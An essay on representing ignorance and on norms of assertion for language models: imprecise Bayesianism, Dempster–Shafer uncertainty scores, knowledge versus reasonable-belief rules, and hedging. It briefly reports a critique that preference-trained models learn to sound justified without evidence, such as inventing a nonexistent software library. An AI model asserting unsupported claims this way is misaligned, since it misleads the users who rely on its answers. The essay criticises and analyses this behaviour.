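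Vallinder, in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, illustrates the difficulty with three urns of 100 marbles each. The first holds 50 black and 50 white marbles. The second holds only black and white marbles, in an unknown ratio. Nothing is known about the colours in the third. The probability of drawing a black marble at random from the first urn is 0.5. Many people would also say 0.5 for the second, because they have no reason to favour either colour. The same reasoning gives 0.5 for the third urn if the options are "black" and "not black", but 1/11 if the options are the eleven basic colour words of English. The answer for the third urn therefore depends on how the options are listed, which is not evidence about the urn.

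Joyce's solution is to represent a person's opinion as the set of all probability functions that the evidence allows. For the first urn, all of these functions give 0.5, while for the second they cover every value from 0 to 1. A claim counts as more likely than not only if every function in the set gives it more than 0.5. A model that followed this approach could say "50%" about a fair coin and "I can't put a number on it" about an unfamiliar one.

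The set also lets someone stay neutral about related questions when they have no evidence. *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* describes an alien coin whose behaviour nobody knows. If someone gives each toss a 0.5 chance of landing on side 1, and expects one toss to reveal only a little about the next, they must give two such landings in a row a probability of about 0.26. They are then fairly confident that it won't happen, with no evidence either way. A range from 0 to 1 can apply to both the single toss and the pair.

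But someone who starts with a range of 0 to 1 may never learn anything. The philosopher Roger White pointed out this problem, which Vallinder calls belief inertia. A function that gives a claim a probability of 0 or 1 will keep doing so whatever the evidence, unless the evidence contradicts that function outright. If the set contains one function that gives the claim 0 and another that gives it 1, the range stays at 0 to 1 even after a thousand tosses that all land on the same side.

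Removing the dogmatic functions does not solve the problem. The remaining open-minded functions may include one equivalent to having already seen about a million failures. After 700 successes in 1,000 trials, that function puts the chance of another success at roughly 0.0007. For any amount of data, the set contains a function that the data has hardly changed. Vallinder argues that this problem affects almost all beliefs, because a person whose opinions must reflect only the evidence has to begin life with nearly every function in the set. A language model built on this principle would keep hedging about almost everything, however much evidence it had.

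Joyce accepts that inertia occurs in some cases, such as the unknown coin. Susanna Rinard rejects the full range from 0 to 1, so a person might start with 0.01 to 0.99 and also leave out probability functions that treat the evidence as irrelevant. *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* objects that no evidence supports choosing 0.01 over 0.001, and that the narrower range makes people confident that a long enough run of identical tosses will not occur. It recommends Kyburg's system, which derives its ranges from known frequencies. *How to be an imprecise impermissivist* (Bradley 2022) replies that inertia does not arise for a large class of imprecise credences.

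In a model from the statistician Peter Walley, a set of probability functions can start with almost no information and still narrow as data arrive. Every function gives its starting assumptions the same weight, for instance that of two imaginary trials, but the assumed share of successes in those trials varies across the set. Before any data, the probability of success ranges effectively from 0 to 1. The range is 0.58 to 0.75 after 7 successes in 10 trials, and 0.699 to 0.701 after 700 in 1,000. Kyburg's formula then gives a weight of 0.83 for the small sample and 0.998 for the large one.

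The choice of two imaginary trials, rather than one or ten, is still arbitrary. Vallinder concludes that an imprecise Bayesian has to accept some subjective choice of this kind, and that doing so gives up much of the advantage over ordinary Bayesianism. This is a serious problem for philosophers who want evidence alone to determine belief. It matters less to a developer, who has to make arbitrary choices anyway and can at least publish them.

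### Belief functions

Evidence theory, also called Dempster–Shafer theory, represents ignorance by distributing a total mass of 1 over sets of possibilities. Some of the mass can go to a set of several possibilities without being divided among them. For the sleep medicine, someone might assign 0.3 to "it causes falls" and the remaining 0.7 to the set containing both "it causes falls" and "it does not". The belief in a claim is the mass that definitely supports it, here 0.3. Its plausibility is all the mass that does not rule it out, here 1. An ordinary probability of 0.3 would imply a probability of 0.7 that the medicine does not cause falls, even though no one has shown that.

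The theory also has a rule for combining evidence from independent sources. Two sources that each assign 0.3 to the claim produce a combined belief of 1 − 0.7², or 0.51, and ten produce 0.97. If the ten are copies, the result is as inflated as it was under Bayes' rule, so anyone using the theory must still check where the reports came from, even though it can represent ignorance.

To make a decision, users of the theory often convert masses back into probabilities by dividing each shared mass equally among the possibilities it covers. The sleep-medicine claim would get a probability of 0.3 plus half of 0.7, or 0.65. The result depends on how one lists the possibilities, which was also the difficulty with the third urn.

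### Measuring ignorance in language models

Semantic entropy is a common measure of a language model's uncertainty. The researcher asks the model the same question several times, groups answers that have the same meaning, and calculates how widely the model's probability is spread over the groups. The usual calculation rescales the probabilities of the sampled answers to add up to 1, so it ignores answers that the model might have given but did not.

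*Evidential Semantic Entropy for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (Kunitomo-Jacquin, Marrese-Taylor and colleagues, 2026) uses a hypothetical example to show that semantic entropy does not measure how much of the model's probability the sampled answers cover. The question is whose coronation William Walton wrote the march "Crown Imperial" for, and the five sampled answers name George VI, Edward VIII and Queen Elizabeth. In one scenario these answers account for 80% of the model's probability, and in the other only 40%. The proportions among them are the same, so semantic entropy is identical in both.

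The method uses evidence theory to keep the missing probability. It assigns the 20% or 60% to the set of all possible answers, because it could belong to any of them. It also treats "Queen Elizabeth" as a vaguer answer that includes "Queen Elizabeth II". It then divides the shared masses equally and calculates the entropy, which is 1.83 for the first scenario and 2.20 for the second, where a higher score means more uncertainty.

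Across ten models and four sets of questions, the method predicted errors better than each of seven alternatives in significantly more than half of the 40 experiments. The gains were modest. For one version of Llama 2, a 2023 model, the method ranked a wrong trivia answer as more uncertain than a right one 83% of the time, compared with 82% for semantic entropy. The method needs access to the model's probabilities and works only for short answers, because any particular long answer is so improbable that nearly all the probability would count as missing.

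The new method also measures how much of the model's output remains unseen, not how much evidence exists in the world. When Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues asked a model who created the fictional Sergeant Cuff, it answered Charles Dickens instead of Wilkie Collins. The model's samples all agreed, so semantic entropy was 0, and the new method raised the uncertainty score only to 0.47. A correct answer about astronomy scored 0.28.

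In *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026) take the imprecise-probability approach. They attach five adapters, small sets of additional weights, to one language model. They train each adapter on the same data but with different settings, so the five disagree where the data don't settle the answer. An answer's lower probability is the lowest that any adapter gives it, and its upper probability is the highest.

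The system commits to an answer only if its lower probability exceeds the upper probability of every alternative. If the adapters give "Paris" between 0.6 and 0.8 and no other answer more than 0.3, the system commits to Paris. If one adapter gives "Lyon" 0.65, the system returns both cities. The rule needs no threshold, but a developer can add one to account for the stakes by requiring the lower probability to be at least *κ*/(1 + *κ*), where a right answer gains 1 point and a wrong one loses *κ*. With a penalty of 2, the threshold is 0.67. Plain assertion overtakes silence at the same threshold under the original payoffs for OpenAI's ranking, but here the lower probability has to reach it.

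On multiple-choice questions, the system committed to an answer 73% to 91% of the time, and 89% to 98% of those answers were correct. Manchingal and colleagues also took questions about a passage of text and replaced the passage with the wrong one. This reduced the share of open-ended questions on which the system committed to an answer from 31–48%, depending on the underlying model, to 4–8%. The system therefore answered less often when it lost the evidence, as an honesty rule based on support would require. On multiple-choice questions, it still committed about two-thirds of the time after a similar change, and those answers remained accurate, presumably because the models had already learned many of the facts.

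The width of these ranges is a poor measure of weight in Keynes's sense. More evidence usually narrows a range, but adding an adapter can only widen these or leave them unchanged, because they run from the lowest value to the highest. Five adapters also cover few of the ways training could have gone, so the ranges tend to be too narrow, especially when the system is most confident.

The five adapters share an underlying model and the text it learned from, so they can all repeat an error in that text, like ten web pages that copy one report. If the model had learned biology only from textbooks printed in 1950, every adapter would probably give the number of human chromosomes as 48, and the system would commit to that answer.

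## How much support does a plain assertion need?

A teacher who said in 1950 that human cells contain 48 chromosomes had good evidence but was wrong. Philosophers disagree about whether such a teacher breaks a rule of assertion. Most accept that a speaker needs some support before making a plain assertion, but their proposals for how much range from certainty to a best guess.

### Four rival rules

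The best-known proposal, from Timothy Williamson, is that one must assert only what one knows. He compares a speaker who breaks this rule to someone who gives an order without authority. The teacher broke the rule, because the claim was false and nobody can know a falsehood. Benton softens this verdict in *Knowledge is the Norm of Assertion* by separating what is permissible from what is reasonable. The teacher had good reason to think the claim was known, so we excuse the assertion as reasonable even though it wasn't permissible.

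The best argument for the knowledge rule is that it explains so much of ordinary conversation. People treat "What time is the meeting?" and "Do you know what time the meeting is?" as the same request. Someone who can't answer says "I don't know", and nobody expects a further excuse. Benton also points out that "Perhaps Amia went home early; indeed, I know this" sounds strange. If knowledge entitles people to speak plainly, a speaker who knows something has no reason to say "perhaps".

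Jason Stanley proposed a stricter rule, that speakers should assert only what is certain. Vollet (2020), in *Certainty and Assertion*, defends a version in which certainty is a high degree of justification rather than a feeling. Someone convinced by a guru's book that he is a cabbage should still not assert it. The justification needed for certainty depends on the context. A passenger who can see the runway through the window can say it is certain that the plane has landed, while a student in a class on scepticism can reasonably deny that it is certain there is a table in the room. Ordinary speech seems to support the rule. "I know it for sure" seems to mean more than "I know it", which suggests that knowledge leaves some room for doubt. Plain assertion seems to leave none, since "It's raining, but I'm not certain that it is" sounds wrong.

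Jennifer Lackey's more lenient rule allows a claim if the speaker's evidence makes it reasonable to believe. Igor Douven defends a similar rule. On this view the teacher did nothing wrong. Many people would agree, which is the view's main attraction. Lackey's rule also does not require the speaker to believe the claim. A doctor with an irrational distrust of a vaccine could properly tell a patient that it is safe if the evidence shows it is.

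Benton doubts that our sympathy for the teacher is good evidence. In experiments on unintentional rule-breaking, about half of participants denied that the person had broken a rule, although the story made clear that they had. Participants agreed when asked whether the person had broken it unintentionally. They apparently did not want to blame someone blameless. *Truth, Fallibility, and Justification* calls the experimental case for the knowledge rule beyond reasonable doubt, and reports that follow-up studies found a confound in Kneer's contrary results. But Smith (2022), in *Two accounts of assertion*, notes that researchers have also presented experimental work supporting the reasonable-belief rule. These experiments test which rule people apply to one another, and a different rule might better serve the readers of an AI model's answers.

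Mandelkern and Dorst (2022), in *Assertion is Weak*, reject all three rules as too strict. They think speakers may assert whatever they believe, and that belief requires little confidence. For example, Liam thinks it 55% likely that a friend will bring Indian food to dinner, and splits the rest among three other cuisines. If someone asks him what the friend will bring, "He'll bring Indian" is an ordinary reply. Even a probability of 25% can be enough. If Claire holds 500 of the 2,000 tickets in a lottery and nobody else holds more than one, "It'll be Claire" is a natural answer to "Who will win?"

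Mandelkern and Dorst's best argument is that "What do you think will happen in the election?" is a normal way to ask for an assertion, whereas "What are you certain of about the election?" would produce little of interest. They explain this as a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness. "He'll bring something" is certain to be true but useless. The balance depends on the situation, so a speaker who is unsure whether the bank is open should not simply say "It's open" to someone who urgently needs to deposit a cheque.

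Scientists also make plain assertions with moderate support. In *Endorsement and Assertion*, Fleisher discusses the biologist Greger Larson, whose team wrote that genomics and archaeology "reveal" that dogs had a dual origin. Larson later put his confidence in the theory at 7 out of 10, "if I was being bold". Other biologists can discount the wording because they know that scientists use papers to argue for theories. If a language model repeats the sentence to a schoolchild, the child probably can't discount it in the same way.

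The rules lead to different verdicts on the teacher's claim, on Liam's, and on a third claim about a lottery with 2,000 tickets. After the draw, someone who has not heard the result says that a particular ticket has lost.

| Rule: assert only what you... | "48 chromosomes" in 1950 | "Your ticket has lost" (0.9995) | "He'll bring Indian" (0.55) |
|---|---|---|---|
| are certain of | Not allowed, on Stanley's definition | Not allowed | Not allowed |
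| know | Not allowed, but excusable | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| could reasonably believe | Allowed | Disputed | Probably not allowed |
| believe, in the weak sense | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

### Lotteries, rain and "How do you know?"

In Smith's version of the lottery case, Bruce is waiting for the result when someone tells him "Your ticket has lost", purely because of the odds. Bruce would assume that the speaker had heard the result, and would object on learning that they hadn't. The knowledge and certainty rules explain his objection, because the odds make it extremely likely that the ticket lost, but nobody can know it from the odds alone.

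Mandelkern and Dorst describe a conversation in which the same odds seem to be enough for a plain assertion. Miriam has bought a lottery ticket instead of saving for retirement, and her friend Lucy says, "You're not going to win the lottery!" Lucy's assertion sounds fine. Benton concedes that even some defenders of the knowledge rule do not find lottery claims improper, and gives those claims little weight.

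The two cases differ partly in what the listener knows about the evidence. Miriam knows that Lucy is relying only on the odds. Bruce does not know this about the person speaking to him, so he misjudges how good the evidence is. This suggests that a plain assertion with thin support is acceptable when the listener can see how thin the support is. People who use language models are usually in Bruce's position, because a model may phrase a guess the same way as a well-known fact or a claim from a retrieved document.

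The second test comes from the philosopher G. E. Moore. "It is raining but I don't know that it is" could easily be true, yet it sounds absurd. The knowledge rule explains why. To assert the sentence properly, a speaker would have to know both that it is raining and that they do not know it is raining. Only truths can be known, so if they knew the second half, it would be true, and they would not know the first.

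The proof fails for reasonable belief because a reasonable belief can be false. Smith argues instead that learning you don't know something undermines your grounds for believing it, so nobody could justifiably believe both halves at once.

Mandelkern and Dorst think the knowledge rule's explanation would also support a stricter rule, because "John will bring Indian, but there's the tiniest chance that he won't" sounds wrong too. If such oddness showed how much support an assertion needs, speakers would need absolute certainty, which nobody has about where a shop keeps its squash. A defender of the certainty rule can reply that the standard for "certain" changes with context. Mandelkern and Dorst answer that the standard should then be able to change mid-sentence, which would make the sentence about John acceptable.

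Mandelkern and Dorst suggest that speakers have to act certain when they assert something, even if they aren't. A game-show contestant who has admitted not knowing when the Seven Years' War began can answer "The war started in 1760" when the host insists on a guess. The contestant can even add, in a separate sentence, that this may not be right. But making the claim and denying knowledge of it in one sentence sounds wrong. Mandelkern and Dorst admit they can't explain why such a rule would exist. If it does, a plain assertion sounds equally sure at a probability of 0.55 and at 0.999, and listeners have to learn the difference from something other than the sentence.

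Finally, "How do you know?" is a natural response to most assertions, and it presupposes that the speaker does know. Benton adds that "You don't know that!" is a stronger challenge, which rejects the speaker's authority altogether. Mandelkern and Dorst reply that the question isn't always appropriate. If Liam says he doesn't know what his friend will bring, then gives a best guess when pressed, it would be bizarre to ask how he knows. They think that in casual conversation the question is often just a request for reasons.

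Even on that reading, it is a useful test of an AI model's answer. Suppose a model states that a sleep medicine causes falls, and the user asks how it knows. If the model can only cite one observational study that found more falls among users, its evidence supports a weaker claim than the one it made.

### Why a fixed probability is not enough

A developer might ignore this debate and let a model assert any claim with a probability of at least 0.95. This rule is stricter than the 0.83 threshold in the earlier payoff example and easy to test. But it applies to one claim at a time, and models often make dozens of claims in a single answer.

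If an answer contains fifty independent claims, each with a 0.95 probability of being true, the probability that all of them are true is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 0.08. The answer very likely contains an error even though every sentence meets the threshold. With 14 or more such claims, an error is more likely than not.

| Probability of each claim | All of 10 claims true | All of 50 claims true |
|---|---|---|
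| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.08 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.95 |

If the claims are linked, as the steps in a chain of evidence can be, the probability that all fifty are true could be anywhere from 0 to 0.95. The expected number of false claims is 2.5 whether or not they are linked.

To make the whole answer 95% likely to be free of errors, a developer would have to require a probability of about 0.999 for each claim, and the model would have to leave out a lot of useful information. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how people use the answer. A lawyer who files the whole text with a court relies on every claim in it, but someone looking up one date in a long biography needs only that date to be right.

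Mandelkern and Dorst have a similar example in which the low probability does no harm. A host has 98 acceptances for a gala, and each guest is 99% likely to come. The chance that they all come is only 37%, but "Ninety-eight" is a good answer to the question of how many guests to expect. Presumably this is because anyone who has organised a party understands that the number is a count of acceptances. A reader of fifty unhedged statements about history has no similar reason to expect that two or three are false.

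The threshold also has a logical problem. Two independent claims at 0.95 have a joint probability of about 0.90, so a model could state them in separate sentences but not join them with "and". In a 2,000-ticket lottery, the model could say of each ticket that it will lose, although one is sure to win. Raising the threshold to 0.9999 does not help, because the same thing happens in a lottery with 20,000 tickets. Douven uses this paradox to argue that high probability alone cannot make a belief reasonable.

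### Is statistical evidence ever enough?

Smith reaches the same conclusion by comparing two goals, knowledge and justified belief. Some goals cannot be pursued separately even though one can be achieved without the other. For example, a runner with no control over the other runners would do exactly the same things whether the goal was to finish as fast as possible or to win in the fastest possible time. Smith thinks knowledge and justified belief are related in this way. When a justified belief falls short of knowledge, something has gone wrong that the believer is unaware of. Suppose someone sees a dog disguised as a sheep and concludes that there is a sheep in the field. There is one, hidden behind a hill, so the belief is true and justified but not knowledge. Nobody could set out to be in that situation, because a person who had disguised the dog and hidden the sheep would know the sheep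 was there.

With a lottery, though, anyone can decide to believe that a ticket has lost because of the odds, while aware that they don't know it. If such a belief were justified, people could aim for justification without aiming for knowledge. Smith concludes that it is not justified, however large the lottery. If so, the reasonable-belief rule would forbid the claim made to Bruce, as the knowledge rule does.

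Smith develops the underlying idea elsewhere as "normic support". Evidence gives a claim normic support if, given that evidence, the claim's falsehood would need more explanation than its truth. If a newspaper prints the wrong winning number, something must explain the error, such as a typo. If a ticket wins against odds of 2,000 to 1, no explanation is needed, because some ticket had to win. So the newspaper gives normic support to the claim that a ticket lost, but the odds don't, even if the newspaper is wrong more often than one time in 2,000.

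The obvious objection is that a speaker who trusts a newspaper that is right 99% of the time, but refuses to rely on odds of 99.95%, will say more false things than one who follows the probabilities. Mandelkern and Dorst would add that Lucy relied only on odds and spoke perfectly well. It is also hard to say exactly which evidence is merely statistical. A drug trial provides statistical evidence, and an unlucky division of patients into groups can produce a misleading result without anyone making a mistake.

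Smith's distinction is still useful for language models. Suppose a user asks whether a particular drug trial was double-blind, and the model answers "yes" only because 95% of similar trials are. Nothing in its evidence is about this trial. If the answer is wrong, there is no faulty source to correct, and the model will make the same mistake about every unusual trial. If the model had read the trial report, an error would probably have a cause that someone could find. A user who asks about one trial wants evidence about that trial, although a developer who cares only about the error rate could ignore the difference. The model could properly state that most similar trials are double-blind, a weaker claim that its evidence fully supports.

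### Do language models assert anything?

All four rules apply to speakers, and it is disputed whether a language model is one. Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, set two requirements for a system to make assertions. It must produce outputs whose function is to describe the world, and the people it deals with must be able to sanction it. A model trained only to predict text fails the first requirement. A model further trained to be correct, or to stick to its sources, may meet the first but fails the second.

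Williams and Bayne (2024) explain in *Chatting with Bots* that sanctioning, in this sense, has three conditions: listeners keep track of the speaker's credibility, the speaker is sensitive to this, and losing credibility is bad for the speaker. Butlin and Viebahn think some chatbots may meet the first two, since people notice which models are reliable and human ratings shape how a model behaves. But they see little reason to think that a current chatbot is conscious or cares about anything, so losing credibility cannot be bad for it. They compare it to a thermometer that recalibrates itself after enough users press a button to report wrong readings. Nobody would say that the users were punishing the thermometer or that it was making assertions.

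Williams and Bayne draw a different conclusion from the same facts. When a toddler asked about the day says "zoo!", it is unclear whether this is an assertion, since the child only partly understands the words and has little notion of credibility. They call this proto-assertion and place chatbots in the same category. Chatbots have some features of a speaker, such as defending claims and withdrawing them when challenged, and have others only to a limited degree. The thermometer also meets two of the three conditions, so the distinction between it and a chatbot must depend heavily on these other features.

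Other philosophers identify different problems. Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, argues that assertion depends on a kind of respect, a disposition to get things right for one's listener. Models lack this respect, on his account, because anyone who shows it is owed it in return, and we do not owe it to a chatbot. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, treats conversation with a chatbot as make-believe. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, go furthest, arguing that a model's sentences have no literal meaning because the model lacks the necessary intentions.

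On the other side, Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever suspect that existing theories are too closely modelled on humans. Williams and Bayne object that Cappelen and Dever have not produced the better theory their view needs. Almotahari quotes a simpler argument from Freiman and Miller. If an airport employee's announcement over a loudspeaker is an assertion, the same announcement should also be an assertion when a computer makes it, because passengers learn from it in the same way.

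Perhaps a chatbot's assertion belongs to someone else, such as the company that runs it. A father who sends his daughter to buy flour is responsible for the request she makes, and a company might be responsible for its chatbot's statements in the same way. Williams and Bayne reply that a general-purpose chatbot usually has nobody in the father's role, because nobody chose or approved its words. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* argues that this creates a special kind of responsibility gap, since the commitments people make in speech are directed at particular people.

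Courts can assign liability without settling how much support an assertion needs. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) reports that the Higher Regional Court of Hamm in Germany held a medical practice liable for misstatements by its website chatbot. The court rejected the defence that the chatbot was a third party. A 2024 Canadian decision was similar.

### The charge that models assert without justification

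DeVilling holds that a model that states "The meeting is at 3 PM" without access to a calendar has made an unjustified assertion, even though it has no beliefs. DeVilling argues that models make such assertions systematically because developers train them on the preferences of human raters, who tend to favour confident and complete answers. The models therefore learn to sound justified whether or not they are.

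The charge is convincing when the model could not have had the evidence, as in DeVilling's example of a coding assistant that explains how to use a nonexistent software library and claims the library is faster than the standard one. The charge is less convincing when applied to everything a model produces. A model that has just read the calendar has the same justification for "The meeting is at 3 PM" as a person who has read it, and if reliable recall can justify a belief, some answers from memory may be justified too. DeVilling also counts as fabricated a model's estimate that, "based on typical shipping times", a parcel should arrive in three to five business days. That wording makes it clear to the user that the evidence is only statistical, whereas "Your package arrives Tuesday" would hide this.

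### Moore's paradox in language models

If models had learned the rules of assertion, they should at least find Moorean sentences odd. *Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, October 2026) tested 12 models, each with and without a reasoning step before the answer. Eleven were models with downloadable weights from the Qwen3.5, K2-Horizon and Gemma 4 families, and the other was Claude Haiku 5.5.

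The researchers wrote sentences about 200 everyday facts, such as whether a side gate is closed. Each fact appeared in a Moorean sentence ("The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that"), a normal sentence and a contradiction. The models judged whether a speaker named Robin made sense. In the pooled results, the models accepted the normal sentences most often, the Moorean ones less often and the contradictions least often, as people do. Most rewordings did not make the Moorean sentences more acceptable.

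In another test, Robin read "The side gate is closed" aloud from a worksheet and added "but I don't believe that". Someone reading a line aloud isn't claiming that it's true, so the remark makes sense. The models' acceptance of it rose by an average of 53 percentage points with reasoning and 40 without. The new setting shifted acceptance of normal sentences by only 6 and 15 points. So the models were not just rejecting a familiar string of words.

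Zheng and colleagues then asked the models how likely Robin was to say various things in 12 situations and, separately, which situation she was probably in, given what she said. In one situation, Robin has engineering evidence that a glass skywalk is safe but can't bring herself to believe it. Nearly all the models answered that she might well say it is not safe, which matches her belief but goes against her evidence. Overall, the Qwen, Gemma and Claude models' answers fitted the rule "assert only what you believe" better than "assert only what your evidence justifies".

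The two sets of answers did not match. Models often accepted that a Moorean sentence could have come from a situation where, by their own ratings, Robin would not say it. With reasoning, they did this in 27% to 58% of such situations, depending on the model family, and they did it less often without reasoning. The Qwen and Claude models mentioned Moore by name in more than 89% of their written reasoning. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models had learned the paradox as a fact about sentences rather than working out what a speaker would need in order to say them.

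The models rated how likely Robin was to say something, not whether she should. Their preference for belief over evidence may therefore reflect how people talk, since people tend to say what they believe. The study also does not test which rule the models follow in their own answers. It used English templates, mostly small models and only the belief version of the paradox, so it did not test "It is raining but I don't know that it is."

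### If models only produce text that readers treat as assertion

If the sceptics are right that a language model never asserts anything, blame and excuse would not apply to the model, though they would still apply to the people who built or deployed it. A rule such as "say only what you believe" would not apply to a model that has no beliefs. Lackey's rule would still work with little change, because it requires only that the available evidence would make the claim reasonable to believe. A developer can check that without deciding what, if anything, the model believes.

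The fifty-claim calculation still holds in full because it concerns the sentences, not their author. The lesson of Bruce's lottery ticket also holds. Bruce is misled because he infers from a plain sentence that someone had better evidence than the odds, and he would make the same mistake if the sentence came from a chatbot. Even if Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right that a chatbot's words have no literal meaning, readers will give them one and act on it.

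Asking a model "How do you know?" is still useful as a request for something the reader can check, such as a document or a calculation. The model's own explanation is worth less, because a model can generate a plausible explanation whether or not it had anything to do with the original claim.

The choice between knowledge and reasonable belief becomes less important in practice, because neither a developer nor a user can require a model to be right every time, and a developer following either rule has to look at the evidence. Mandelkern and Dorst's weaker standard suits questions on which everyone understands that the answer is a guess, such as who will win this afternoon's race, but not whether a medicine causes falls, where the user may reasonably assume that somebody has found out.

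## Should a model hedge a claim or make a weaker one?

When the evidence is too weak for a plain assertion, a model can add a hedge ("the medicine probably causes falls") or make a weaker claim ("people who took the medicine fell more often"). Both sound cautious, but a hedge expresses less confidence in the same claim, while a weaker claim is one the model can assert with full confidence.

### What a hedge does

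Benton and van Elswyk (2020), in *Hedged Assertion*, divide hedges into two kinds. Attitudinal hedges report that the speaker has only a weak attitude towards the claim, as in "Jane left the party, I think". Evidential hedges indicate that the speaker's evidence is of a kind people usually consider unreliable, as in "Jane reportedly left the party". Benton and van Elswyk leave out words like "sort of", which make the claim itself vaguer.

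They then ask what level of commitment a hedge starts from, how it lowers that commitment, and whether a hedged assertion is still an assertion. They take the starting level to be knowledge. It sounds odd to hedge a claim and then profess to know it, as in Benton's example about Amia, whereas "Jane, I believe, left the party, but I don't know that she did" sounds normal. Words that work as hedges all express something short of knowledge, which suggests that a plain assertion conveys knowledge.

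Benton and van Elswyk propose that hedges work because speakers' responsibility for a claim depends on how good a position they present themselves as being in to know whether it is true. Someone who says "I guess Jane left" claims only to be guessing, and guessing properly takes much less than knowing. On a rival theory, asserting something is just committing to defend it. Benton and van Elswyk doubt that this theory can explain hedging, because it treats what speakers reveal about their evidence as a side effect of asserting, so changing what they reveal should leave the commitment as strong as before.

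Whether a hedged assertion is an assertion matters most to defenders of the knowledge rule. If it is, the rule wrongly forbids saying "Jane, I guess, left the party" without knowing that she did. Defenders can avoid this by classing the remark as a different act, such as a guess or a conjecture, but then there may have to be as many kinds of act as there are degrees of support.

Hedges are also an argument against the more lenient rules of assertion. In *Hedging and the Norm of Belief*, van Elswyk and Willard-Kyle point out that "The talk was about population ethics, I reasonably believe" sounds weaker than the same sentence without the last three words. If a plain assertion required only reasonable belief, adding those words should make no difference. A defender of the lenient rule could reply that people rarely mention the obvious, so a speaker who mentions having a reasonable belief suggests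 some doubt.

### Replacing the signal of knowledge

Van Elswyk's *Hedging in discourse* gives a more detailed theory, in which a plain declarative sentence signals by default that the speaker knows it to be true, and a hedge replaces that signal with a weaker one. This explains why "How do you know?" is a natural response to "The monstera wilted" but not to "The monstera wilted, I think". The theory assumes that plain sentences signal knowledge, which Mandelkern and Dorst deny.

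Whether a word like "probably" hedges a claim depends on the question being answered. If a user asks whether a sleep medicine causes falls, "It probably does" is a hedged causal claim. If the user asks whether it is likely that the medicine causes falls, the same reply is an unhedged claim that causation is more likely than not, and it presents that probability as known.

A hedge also doesn't have to describe the speaker. "Theresa thinks the monstera wilted" is a hedged answer to the question about plants, although it reveals nothing about what the speaker thinks. Philosophers dispute whether language models think anything, but a model can hedge without attributing a belief to itself, as in "Some researchers suspect that it causes falls."

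### What the listener may believe

In the later paper *Hedged testimony*, van Elswyk proposes that speakers should use any sentence, hedged or plain, only if they are in the position it signals. Saying "It causes falls" requires knowledge, while "It probably causes falls" requires only that this be probable, and "It's possible that it causes falls" requires only that it be possible. Speakers are responsible for being in the position they signalled, not for the truth of the claim. A model that says "probably" on good evidence has therefore done nothing wrong if the claim turns out to be false, although OpenAI's ranking would place that answer second from the bottom.

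Under the rule, listeners also may not take the speaker's word for anything stronger than the position the speaker signalled. Suppose a model says it is possible that a medicine causes falls, and the user tells a friend that the medicine does cause falls. If the friend objects, the user has to defend the stronger claim without relying on the model's word.

Without hedges, speakers who don't know something would have to stay silent or pretend to know it. Van Elswyk argues that hedges survive because listeners can learn from them that a claim is risky to rely on, and that listeners would have stopped paying attention to hedges if only speakers benefited. Some theorists instead think people hedge mainly to protect their reputations. "Don't hold me to this, but the corgi splooted" limits the speaker's responsibility without warning listeners that the claim is risky, so it doesn't count as a hedge.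 A standing notice that a chatbot can make mistakes has a similar defect, because users can't learn from it which claims are weak.

Hedging something one knows does not break the rule, since a person who knows something also thinks it. But it suggests that the speaker doesn't know, and it gives listeners less reason to believe the claim than the speaker could have given them. People do this to avoid blame or to be polite. A developer worried about lawsuits has a similar motive for making a model say "may" about well-established facts, and users would be worse off as a result.

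### Four answers about the sleep medicine

A model that has only the invented observational study, and will not plainly assert that the medicine causes falls, has four main alternatives.

| Response | What it conveys | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the commitment: "It probably causes falls" | Causation is more likely than not | The reason for the doubt |
| Reduce the content: "It is associated with falls" | Users fall more often | Whether the medicine is the cause |
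| Name the basis: "One observational study found more falls among users" | What kind of evidence there is, and how little | How likely the medicine is to be the cause |
| Omit the claim | Nothing, or that falls are not a concern | The finding itself |

Only "It probably causes falls" answers the user's question, but the evidence may not support it. With the earlier figures for an observational study, the probability of causation is only 0.33. "It may cause falls" would be accurate, but it would be just as accurate if the probability were 0.05.

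"It is associated with falls" is still a plain assertion, so it requires knowledge. The study may not provide that knowledge, because it covered only people over 65 and the sentence covers users of every age. To match the evidence, the model would have to limit the claim to people over 65 as well as weaken its causal content.

Naming the evidence for a claim gives the user something to look up, but the claim can still overstate what the evidence showed. "One observational study found that the medicine causes falls" credits the study with a result it could not have produced. Naming a source can also make readers more confident in a claim, not less, as "A randomized trial of 16,000 women found" probably would.

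Leaving out a claim is safe only if readers infer nothing from its absence. If a user asks for a list of a medicine's side effects and the list doesn't include falls, the user may conclude that the medicine doesn't cause falls.

The illustrative payoffs used earlier for OpenAI's ranking show how much the choice can matter. At a probability of one third, the hedged causal claim averages 1.2 × 1/3 − 0.5, or −0.1, which is worse than silence. Suppose a plain report of the study is 97% likely to be accurate, and scores only 0.4 if accurate, because it answers part of the question, and −2 if inaccurate. It then averages 0.97 × 0.4 − 0.03 × 2, or about 0.33. It would still beat silence if an accurate report scored only 0.07.

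### Removing claims until an error bound holds

Researchers have automated some of these choices, starting with omission. In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (2024), Mohri and Hashimoto break an answer into sub-claims, score the model's confidence in each, and remove those below a threshold. In their example, a model writes that Abraham Lincoln was the 16th president and was born in Idaho, then says what he was best known for. Lincoln was born in Kentucky, so a good threshold would remove the birthplace and keep the rest.

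The threshold comes from a set of answers whose errors are known. As *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) restates the method, each answer's score is the lowest threshold such that, at that threshold and every higher one, all the remaining claims follow from the truth. Raising the threshold can only remove claims.

Suppose a developer has 99 such answers and wants at least 90% of new answers to contain no false claims. The developer sorts the 99 scores from lowest to highest and uses the 90th as the threshold. If a new answer resembles the old ones, its score is equally likely to fall in any of 100 places in the order, so the threshold has at least a 90% chance of being high enough for it.

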